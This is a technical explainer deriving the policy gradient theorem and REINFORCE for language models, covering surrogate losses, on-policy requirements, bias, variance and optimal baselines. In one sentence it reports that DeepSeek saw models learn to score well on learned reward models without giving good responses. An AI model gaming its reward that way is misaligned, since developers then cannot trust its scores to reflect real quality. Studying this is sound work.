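# The policy gradient theorem and REINFORCE for language models: what unbiasedness does and does not guarantee

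## Training a text generator from a reward

REINFORCE is an algorithm for training a system whose outputs are partly random, using only a numerical grade for each output, called the reward. To train a language model, the algorithm repeatedly has the model generate some responses, gets a reward for each from a grader, and adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with high rewards become more likely relative to the rest. Learning from rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. REINFORCE is an early policy gradient method. These methods estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which the average reward rises fastest, and move the parameters a small step that way. According to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), the most common reinforcement learning algorithms in post-training are policy gradient methods. Post-training is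 the stage that turns a model fitted to large amounts of raw text into an assistant or a problem solver.

### Tokens, responses and the policy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It starts from a prompt, such as a user's question. For the next position its neural network computes one number per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts these numbers $z_1,\dots,z_V$ into probabilities:

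$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V}e^{z_j}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and the numbers 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The text that follows the prompt is the response.

Each draw depends on the prompt and on the tokens already drawn, so the probability of a whole response is a product of token probabilities:

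$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_{<2})\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_{<T})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, defines the policy as this probability distribution over possible responses, so the language model is itself the policy. The term comes from robotics and game playing, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

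Such products shrink quickly. If each of 500 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the whole response would have a probability of about $10^{-23}$. Software therefore uses the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (here about −53) and avoids numbers too small for the machine to store.

Training needs a single quantity to increase. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, write it as

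$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The expected reward is the average of the reward $r$ over prompts drawn from a distribution $\mu$ and responses drawn from the policy. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the model's success rate. A model that solves one problem 80% of the time and another 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.45 when the two problems come up equally often. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats this objective as the common starting point of every policy gradient method for language models and classifies the methods by what each one changes in it.

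Ordinary language-model training instead raises the probability of supplied texts, one token at a time. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) identifies two faults in this method for translation: the training target does not reflect the score people use to judge the output, and training never exposes the model to wrong translations, so it does not teach the model that some are better than others. A reward can grade any response the model produces, including ones no person would have written.

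### Where the reward comes from

Two kinds of reward are common. The first is the output of a reward model, a separate neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a judge has marked one as better. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a binary classifier on such pairs. The standard loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_+)-r_\phi(x,y_-)\big)$, where $r_\phi$ is the reward model, $x$ the prompt, $y_+$ the preferred response, $y_-$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other, the predicted chance that the judge would choose it is 88%. The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so the absolute level of a score has no fixed meaning.

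The second kind is an automatic check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used one to train a model to reason. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler and a set of test cases graded the code. A further reward encouraged the model to place its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models on these tasks because, in large-scale training, it had seen models learn to score well on them without giving good responses. It still needed them for writing and general questions, where no program can verify an answer. It trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses ranked by another language model, so human preference influenced that reward only indirectly.

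The training algorithm treats both kinds of reward function the same way. Each takes a finished response and returns one number, without indicating which tokens were responsible for it. Most of what follows takes the reward as given and sets aside whether it measures what the developer cares about.

### Why backpropagation does not reach the reward

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the final score to calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would have changed that score. This requires every step of the calculation to respond smoothly to small changes. Drawing a token breaks this requirement, because a slight change in a parameter changes the probabilities slightly, but the token drawn either stays the same or jumps to a different one. An automatic check that compares two answers causes the same problem, since its output has no useful slope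 either.

Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which gave REINFORCE its name, considers whether derivatives can be passed through a random draw. This fails for a unit whose output $y$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. For example, the scores $y$ and $y^2$ agree on both possible outputs, so both have average $p$, which grows at rate 1 as $p$ grows. Yet the average slope of the score with respect to the output is 1 for $y$ and $2p$ for $y^2$. The slope depends on how the score is extended to outputs that never occur, so it does not reliably show how the average score changes with $p$. Continuous outputs can avoid this problem. A draw from a normal distribution equals its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard normal random number, and this expression has ordinary derivatives with respect to the mean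 and standard deviation.

One could also try to make text continuous. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) fed their network a weighted mixture of the most likely words instead of a single chosen word, which kept the whole chain differentiable. On German-to-English translation, this scored 17.77 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, against 17.74 for ordinary training. The comparison doesn't cleanly test the idea, because they still trained the network on next-word prediction and never on BLEU itself.

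Unlike any single response, the expected reward changes smoothly with the parameters, because it is a sum over responses of probability times reward. In principle one could compute that sum and differentiate it, but it has too many terms. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are $2.7\times10^{13}$ possible responses of three tokens, and about $10^{895}$ of 200 tokens. Most of these are gibberish with negligible probability, and Ahmadian and colleagues stress that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. But even two plausible choices at each of 200 positions make more than $10^{60}$ responses, and DeepSeek-AI allowed much longer responses, of up to 32,768 tokens and later 65,536.

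The remaining option is to sample a manageable number of responses and use them to estimate which way to move the model's parameters. REINFORCE does this using an identity that rewrites the gradient of the expected reward as an average over responses drawn from the policy, so the gradient can be estimated from a sample.

### Estimators, bias and variance

An estimator is a rule that turns random data into a guess at some fixed quantity. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, and a developer estimates this rate by sampling 16 responses and recording the fraction that are correct. The estimate varies between batches, typically by about 10 percentage points around the true 20%. In about 3% of batches, no response is correct and the estimate is zero. But the average estimate over all possible batches is exactly 20%.

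The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average over all possible samples and the true value. An estimator with zero bias is unbiased. The variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and its own average, so it measures scatter, wherever the centre lies. Neither number alone indicates how far a typical estimate falls from the truth. The mean squared error does, and it splits into the two:

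$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat g-g)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g]-g\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)$$

with $g$ the true value and $\hat g$ the estimate. In words, mean squared error is bias squared plus variance. A gradient has one component for every parameter, and the errors of the components add.

A slightly biased estimator can have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one. Suppose the true value is 10. Estimator A returns 7 or 13 with equal chance, so it is unbiased, and its variance and mean squared error are both 9. Estimator B returns 7 or 11 with equal chance. Its average is 9, so its bias is −1. Its variance is 4, so its mean squared error is (−1)² + 4 = 5. B is the better choice for someone who gets only one estimate.

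The preference changes with more data. Averaging $n$ independent estimates divides the variance by $n$ and leaves the bias where it was:

| Estimates averaged | Error of A (unbiased) | Error of B (biased) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.04 |

Training a language model falls between the first row and the last. Each update uses one batch, which favours low variance. But a run has thousands of small updates, over which independent errors tend to cancel and a consistent error in one direction accumulates. The comparison is rough because each update changes the parameters, and with them the true gradient.

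The expected reward is an average over responses from the current policy, and each update changes that policy. Plain REINFORCE is therefore unbiased only if its data is on-policy, meaning that the responses come from exactly the model that the next update will change. Any other data is off-policy. Lambert notes that writers on preference training use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from roughly the same version of a model.

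### From 1992 to reasoning models

Williams coined the name REINFORCE as an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In modern terms, each parameter changes by the product of a step size, the reward minus some reference level, and the derivative of the log-probability of the network's sampled output. Williams proved that with a common step size the average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward, but observed that the method was generally very slow even when it succeeded. Researchers began using it for text generation around 2015. Ranzato and colleagues applied it to translation, summarisation and image captioning, and found that it never converged in reasonable time from a randomly initialised network. They therefore trained on reference texts first, then gradually switched to REINFORCE, beginning with the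 last few words of each sentence. Their translation score rose from 17.74 to 20.73 BLEU. Later translation work continued to use REINFORCE but still found it noisy. For example, *Sequence-Level Training for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes its gradient estimate as unbiased but attributes unstable training to the estimate's high variance.

Researchers began to learn rewards from human comparisons in Atari games in 2017 and in language models from 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT and then ChatGPT made reinforcement learning from human feedback widely known. The default algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more elaborate policy gradient method that adds a second network to predict rewards and a rule that limits how far an update can go. PPO can require four large models in memory at once. In 2024 Ahmadian and colleagues argued that much of this machinery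 solves a problem that a well-pretrained model hardly has, and reported better results from REINFORCE-style methods. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced the same year, also drops the second network and compares each response with others to the same prompt. It became prominent in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. A precursor of that model, trained with GRPO and automatic checks alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Many variants have followed, and in November 2026 Huang and colleagues still found little consensus among the recipes for leading open models, even on which objective to optimise.

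Most of these algorithms are built on REINFORCE, whose gradient estimate is correct on average, but accept some bias in exchange for less noise, less computation or steadier training. Judging those trades requires knowing what an unbiased gradient guarantees. Williams warned that the theorem about the average update does not imply convergence. In a simple two-action case, the process can settle permanently on the worse action even though its expected movement is always toward the better one. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which training stalls for an exponentially long time even with the exact gradient, which has no sampling error.

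## Deriving the gradient and writing it as a loss

The identity behind REINFORCE needs only the chain rule. Fix a prompt $x$ and write its expected reward, $J_x$, as a sum over all possible responses:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J_x(\theta)&=\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\\
&=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\\
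&=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line moves the gradient inside the sum, where it acts only on the probabilities because the reward does not depend on the parameters. Sampling cannot estimate the sum in this form, because the terms $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ are not probabilities (some are negative) and responses cannot be drawn in proportion to them. The third line therefore multiplies and divides by the probability of the response. The division is safe because softmax never outputs exactly zero. The fourth line uses the log-derivative identity, $\nabla\log u=\nabla u/u$, and the last writes the probability-weighted sum as an average over responses drawn from the policy.

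The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the score of the response. It has one component per parameter and points in the direction that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. The code doesn't multiply by the factor $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ in front of it, because likely responses already appear more often in the sample.

The derivation never differentiates the reward with respect to the text. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, state that the probabilities must vary continuously with the parameters, but the reward may jump from one output to the next. The reward can therefore be a check that returns 0 or 1. Where both methods apply, this estimator tends to have higher variance than one that differentiates through the sample, and its variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions.

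The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its score is too:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)+\cdots+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_{<T})$$

With $N$ prompts and one response to each, the REINFORCE estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i,y_i)\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})$$

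Each term has the correct expected value, so the estimate is unbiased for every $N$, including $N=1$. Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that for a fixed prompt, the estimate is unbiased only for that prompt's gradient. It is unbiased for the gradient of the whole objective when the prompts are sampled from the distribution over which the objective averages.

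### A two-token example

Suppose the model answers a question with a single token, choosing between a correct one and a wrong one. Their logits (the numbers that go into softmax) are $z_c$ and $z_w$, and the correct token has probability $p=0.1$. The reward is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the wrong one, so the expected reward is $p$.

For softmax, the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. With respect to any other token's logit, the derivative is minus that token's probability. The $z_c$ component of the score is therefore $1-p=0.9$ after a correct answer and $-p=-0.1$ after a wrong one. Williams derived the same expression, output minus probability, for a network unit with two possible outputs.

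| Answer drawn | Probability | Reward | Score for $z_c$ | Sample gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| wrong | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

The average sample gradient is $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0=0.09$, which matches the slope of $p$ with respect to $z_c$ from direct differentiation, $p(1-p)=0.09$. But the gradient from a single sample is never 0.09. Nine times in ten it is zero, so the model learns nothing, and once in ten it is 0.9, which is ten times too large.

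### The average score is zero

Averaged over responses from the policy, the score vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Probabilities add up to 1, so no change of parameters can raise them all at once, and the average score is zero. In the two-token case, this average is $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times(-0.1)=0$. The same proof works for a single token given its prefix. Multiplying the token's score by any quantity the prefix determines therefore gives a term that also averages to zero, so adding it to the gradient estimate doesn't change the average gradient.

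Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the expected gradient. If the correct answer earned 2 and the wrong one 1, the sample gradients would be 1.8 and −0.1, and their average would still be $0.18-0.09=0.09$. This is useful for reward models, whose scores have no meaningful zero. It also allows us to subtract a baseline, a number chosen to reduce noise, from the reward. But the constant's effect cancels only on average. If every response earned 1, there would be nothing to learn, yet each sample would still change the parameters.

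### The policy gradient theorem

Reinforcement learning usually concerns longer interactions, in which a system observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that may depend partly on chance. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the general result for this setting. Let $\rho$ be the expected total reward from a starting state, with a reward $k$ steps later counting $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, for a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Then

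$$\nabla_\theta\rho=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The weight $d^\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the policy, with a visit at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. The theorem has the same form when the objective is the long-run average reward per step.

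The important feature of the formula is a missing term. A change in the policy changes which states the system reaches, so one would expect a derivative of $d^\pi$, and computing that would require knowing how the environment responds to each action. The proof shows why it is unnecessary. Let $V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the value of a state. The product rule gives one part from the change in $\pi_\theta$ and another from the change in $Q^\pi$. But $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state, and neither that reward nor the environment's transition probabilities depend on $\theta$. Hence

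$$\nabla_\theta V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\Big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)+\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nabla_\theta V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

The gradient at a state is a local term plus the discounted average of the gradient at the next state. Repeatedly substituting this equation into itself leaves one local term for each state the policy can reach, weighted by $d^\pi$. The policy's influence on later states is still included in $Q^\pi$, which counts all the reward that follows an action, including reward from those states.

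Text generation is an unusually easy case. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, sets out a correspondence along these lines:

| Theorem | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Change of state | The token joins the end of the text, with no randomness |
| Discount rate | Usually 1, so no discounting |
| Reward | One grade when the response ends |

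In many control problems, it is hard to sample states with the correct frequencies. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) observe in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that text generation doesn't have this difficulty, because sampling a response from the model also samples all its prefixes with the correct frequencies.

It also matters that rewards are not discounted. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 500 tokens away would count for less than 1% of its value, so training would strongly favour short answers. Discounting would also require multiplying the score at each position by $\gamma^t$, which is easy to forget in code. With $\gamma=1$, this factor is 1 at every position.

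### One action or many

There are two ways to apply the theorem to a language model. One can treat the whole response as a single action, whose gradient estimate is the reward times the response's score. Or one can treat each token as an action and multiply its score by the reward that follows it. Since the only reward comes at the end, the reward that follows is $r(x,y)$ at every position, and

$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

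The two estimates are therefore identical for every sample. They also agree with the theorem, which has $Q^\pi$ where this formula has the final reward, because $Q^\pi$ is by definition the average final reward over all responses that share a given prefix and next token.

He and colleagues extend the argument to cases where individual tokens have their own rewards but nobody can measure them. If the grade for the response equals the sum of those hidden rewards, multiplying every token's score by the grade still gives an unbiased gradient. The prefix before a token already determines the hidden rewards of earlier tokens, so the product of those rewards and the token's score averages to zero, leaving only the rewards that the token could affect.

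This theorem concerns only the average, so it cannot fully support the claim in their title. A response with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth gets one low grade, and the update treats all ten steps alike. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as an open problem for language models. Williams had already found the multi-step version of REINFORCE especially slow, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all earlier steps.

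### The surrogate loss

Neural-network software does not usually ask for a gradient. It asks for an expression to minimise and differentiates it automatically. So the programmer needs an expression whose derivative is $-\hat g$, with the minus sign because the software minimises and the aim is to increase reward. The simplest one is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})$$

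where the software treats the responses and the rewards $r_i$ as constants. This is a surrogate loss. Schulman and colleagues proved that the same construction gives an unbiased gradient for any calculation that mixes random draws with differentiable steps, so ordinary backpropagation can do the rest. In pseudocode, one training step looks like this:

```
prompts   = draw_prompts(N)
responses = sample(model, prompts)
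rewards   = hold_constant(grade(prompts, responses))

logp  = token_log_probs(model, prompts, responses)
total = sum_over_tokens(logp * response_mask)
loss  = -mean(rewards * total)

backpropagate(loss)
update(model)
```

The mask is 1 for tokens the model generated and 0 for the prompt and any padding. The end token also gets a 1, because the model generates it and its probability is a factor in the probability of the response. Generation and grading need no gradients. The program then runs the finished text through the model once more to compute all the token log-probabilities in parallel.

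The surrogate has the right first derivative, but its higher derivatives are generally wrong. *DiCE* (2018), a paper on higher-order gradients, notes that treating the sampled costs as constants removes their dependence on the parameters. In the two-token example, the true second derivative of the expected reward with respect to $z_c$ is 0.072. Differentiating the surrogate twice, averaging, and flipping the sign back gives −0.009, so an optimiser that relied on this curvature would be using a value with the wrong sign.

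### Why the loss does not measure progress

The value of the surrogate loss is not an estimate of anything the developer wants to know. In the two-token example a correct answer contributes $-\log p$ and a wrong one contributes 0, so the average loss is $-p\log p$:

| Success rate | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 |

The loss rises as the model improves from 10% to 37%, then later falls. The gradient is correct throughout because the software holds the sampled responses fixed and differentiates their log-probabilities, without accounting for how a different policy would have produced different responses.

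Many trainers use another surrogate, which replaces the log-probability with the current probability divided by its value at the time of sampling. Schulman and colleagues show that it has the same gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open language model, uses a version with one ratio per token and subtracts from each reward the average for responses to the same prompt. When the current probabilities equal those at sampling, every ratio is 1 and the reward part of this objective is zero, whether the model solves 5% of its problems or 95%. Progress is visible instead in the average reward on fresh responses.

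OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, says more bluntly, "The loss function means nothing." It is warning readers used to supervised learning, where a falling loss on a fixed dataset is usually a good sign. The two losses look similar in code because supervised training on example texts minimises $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the surrogate is the same expression multiplied by the reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, a single REINFORCE step is the same as a supervised step on the model's own correct answers, up to a scale factor.

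The resemblance ends after that step. Suppose answer A earns 1 and answer B earns 0.5, and the model currently gives A a probability of 0.1. A batch of ten responses contains one A and nine Bs. At this point, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to A's logit is 0.045, which equals the true slope of the expected reward. If the developer then treats the batch as a fixed dataset and keeps minimising, the loss reaches its minimum when the probability of A is $1/(1+9\times0.5)$, or about 0.18, and training stops there. The expected reward is still rising, with a slope of 0.074, and its maximum is at probability 1. The batch contains nine Bs because the old policy gave B a probability of 0.9, and minimising the loss preserves part of that imbalance. If the developer drew new samples after each update, A would appear more often in each batch and its probability would keep rising.

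Negative rewards make the problem worse. A response with a reward of −1 contributes $+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the loss, which falls without limit as the response becomes less likely. The loss does not control which other responses gain the lost probability. OpenAI warns that performance can collapse, and usually does, when one drives the loss on a given batch towards minus infinity. After the first step, a trainer must either draw new responses or correct for the change in the policy.

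### What unbiasedness requires

The derivation gives an exact guarantee, but only under conditions that ordinary training code can easily break.

**Samples must come from exactly the distribution that the trainer differentiates.** This includes sampling settings such as temperature, which divides every logit by a number $T$ before softmax, so low temperatures favour the most likely tokens. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows that any temperature other than 1 makes the data off-policy if the trainer still uses the unscaled probabilities. At $T=0.5$, the correct token in the two-token example has a probability of about 0.012 instead of 0.1. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average gradient falls from 0.09 to 0.011. With rewards of 2 and 1, it becomes −0.077, so training makes the correct answer less likely. This happens because the average score under the sampler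 is no longer zero, so the constant part of the reward no longer cancels. Dividing the logits by the same $T$ in the trainer restores unbiasedness, though the objective is then the expected reward at that temperature.

Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a set total probability. With the total set at 0.9, the wrong token in the example reaches it alone. The model then never samples the correct token, and no reweighting can make up for answers that never occur. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a partial remedy, which is to record which tokens the sampler kept at each position and apply the same restriction when the trainer computes probabilities. In DeepSeek's experience, top-p sampling with this correction kept the model's language consistent during training. In theory the correction is still imperfect, because the derivation assumes that probabilities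 change continuously, and the restricted probabilities jump whenever a token enters or leaves the kept set. Even with identical settings, the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities, which *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) analyses as a source of gradient bias.

**The reward must not depend on the parameters, unless the gradient accounts for it.** A noisy grader is harmless if its average grade for a given response is the reward one wants. But if the parameters enter the reward itself, the product rule adds a term:

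$$\nabla_\theta J_x=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a reward of this kind. The model writes reasoning, and one version of the reward is the probability that the same model then assigns to a reference answer. One part of the gradient reinforces the reasoning, and the other trains the model directly on the answer's tokens. Both are multiplied by the reward. A program that holds the reward constant omits the second part. If the hold is simply removed, the program computes $\log\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ where the formula has $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$. The correct surrogate keeps the product with the reward held constant and adds the differentiable reward as a separate term. Penalties for moving away from the starting model also depend on the current parameters, so they need similar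 care.

**Selecting responses by their outcome biases the gradient estimate.** Suppose the trainer discards wrong answers and averages over the rest. In the two-token example, every remaining sample gives a gradient of 0.9, ten times the true value. With a single problem this only changes the step size, but with several it also changes how much each problem counts. Problems with success rates of 0.1 and 0.8 have true gradients of 0.09 and 0.16. After filtering, these become 0.9 and 0.2, so the harder problem now has the larger gradient. Favoring harder problems may be sensible, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. Dropping responses that reach the length limit is also a form of selection, because a response's length depends on the tokens the model samples.

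*DeepSeek-V3.2* deliberately drops responses with below-average rewards if the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them, but keeps equally outdated responses with above-average rewards. This selection biases the gradient estimate, but DeepSeek found that it made some otherwise unstable runs more stable, so the bias may well be worth accepting.

A trainer can drop tokens at random without biasing the gradient if it reweights the ones it keeps. *PS-PPO* (2026) saves computation by training on only the beginning of each response, up to a random cutoff. Later tokens are kept less often, so the unweighted estimate is biased. Dividing each kept token's contribution by its probability of being kept restores the full gradient on average, so a token kept a quarter of the time counts four times.

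**The averaging weights must be fixed in advance.** Dividing the total by a constant, such as the number of sampled responses, changes only the scale of the gradient, and the step size can compensate for that. But dividing by something that depends on the responses, such as the length of each one, changes the relative influence of different samples. Lambert notes that dividing by length comes from common coding practice and does not appear in the formal derivation.

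## Subtracting a baseline and choosing the group size

An unbiased gradient estimate can still be too noisy to be useful. In the two-token example, where the correct answer has a probability of 0.1, the sample gradients average 0.09 and have a variance of 0.0729, nine times the square of that average. If the grader adds 10 to every reward, the sample gradients become 9.9 and −1. They still average 0.09, but the variance rises to about 10.7, so a trainer would need about 147 times as many samples for the same precision. The level of a reward model's output is arbitrary, so an offset like this can easily occur. To remove it, the trainer subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward before multiplying by the score:

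$$\hat g=\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

### When the average gradient stays the same

The baseline adds the term $-b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the estimate, and the average gradient stays the same if this term averages to zero. Suppose $b$ may be random and may depend on the prompt, but is independent of the response $y$ once the prompt is fixed. Then

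$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\mid x\big]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid x]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\mid x\big]=0$$

because the average score is zero. Han and Hu point out that this condition allows $b$ to depend on other responses to the same prompt, since the sampler draws them independently. Rewards from earlier batches are allowed for the same reason. The cancellation can fail when a trainer reweights samples from a different policy and clips the weights.

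The first equality may not hold if $b$ depends on $y$, because the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages. For example, if $b$ is the response's own reward, every sample gradient is zero and the model never learns.

A subtler mistake would be to sample two responses and subtract the higher of their two rewards from both. In the two-token example with success rate $p$, only pairs with one correct and one wrong answer would then affect the gradient. The correct answer contributes nothing and the wrong one contributes $(0-1)\times(-p)=p$. Such pairs occur with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the average over both responses is $p^2(1-p)$, which is the true gradient, $p(1-p)$, multiplied by the success rate. A problem the model solves 10% of the time therefore keeps only a tenth of its gradient, and training shifts toward problems that are already easy.

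### The baseline with the least variance

Let $s$ be the score of the response, $\|s\|^2$ the sum of its squared components, and $g$ the true gradient. Adding up the variances of all components gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\|s\|^2\big]-\|g\|^2$$

Only the first term depends on $b$. Its derivative is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(r-b)\|s\|^2]$, which is zero at

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

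The optimal baseline is therefore an average of the rewards in which each response counts in proportion to its squared score norm. Any other baseline adds $(b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ to the variance. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) credits the result to Greensmith and colleagues (2004) and to Weaver and Tao (2001). In the two-token example, looking only at the correct token's logit, $b^*$ is $0.081/0.09=0.9$:

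| Rewards | Baseline | Gradient if correct | Gradient if wrong | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10 | none | 9.9 | −1 | 10.7 |
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0729 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.1 (mean reward) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.0576 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.9 (optimal) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The variance reaches zero only because there are two possible answers, so a single baseline can make both give the same gradient estimate. With more possible answers, some variance remains.

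Most trainers use an estimate of the mean reward as the baseline. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) shows that the mean reward is optimal when the reward is uncorrelated with the squared score. Weaver (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the long-term average reward to be the best constant in a different setting, where a system keeps acting and collecting rewards, and only in the limit as the bias of the gradient estimate approaches zero. In the two-token example, the reward and the squared score are strongly correlated, because the rarer answer always has the larger squared score. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time, the optimal baseline is 0.1. Using the mean reward of 0.9 instead gives a variance of 0.0576, which is 64 times the variance with no baseline.

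Length can cause the same problem in real text. A response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Each token's score averages zero given its prefix, so the cross terms in the squared norm average to zero, and the response's expected squared norm is the sum of the tokens' expected squared norms. Longer responses therefore tend to have larger scores. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* assumes that the squared norm is proportional to length, which turns $b^*$ into a length-weighted average of the rewards.

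Suppose half of the responses are correct and 200 tokens long, and the other half are wrong and 2,000 tokens long. The mean reward is 0.5, but the length-weighted average is $200/2200$, or about 0.09. With one token's squared norm as the unit, the average squared size of the sample gradient is as follows:

| Baseline | Correct answers short | Correct answers long |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 1,000 |
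| mean reward | 275 | 275 |
| length-weighted average | 91 | 91 |

The variance of the gradient estimate is its second moment minus the squared true gradient, which is the same for every baseline. Using the mean reward as the baseline makes the estimate a good deal noisier than using no baseline when wrong answers are longer, but removes most of the noise when correct answers are longer. The mean reward is a reasonable choice when it is unclear which case applies.

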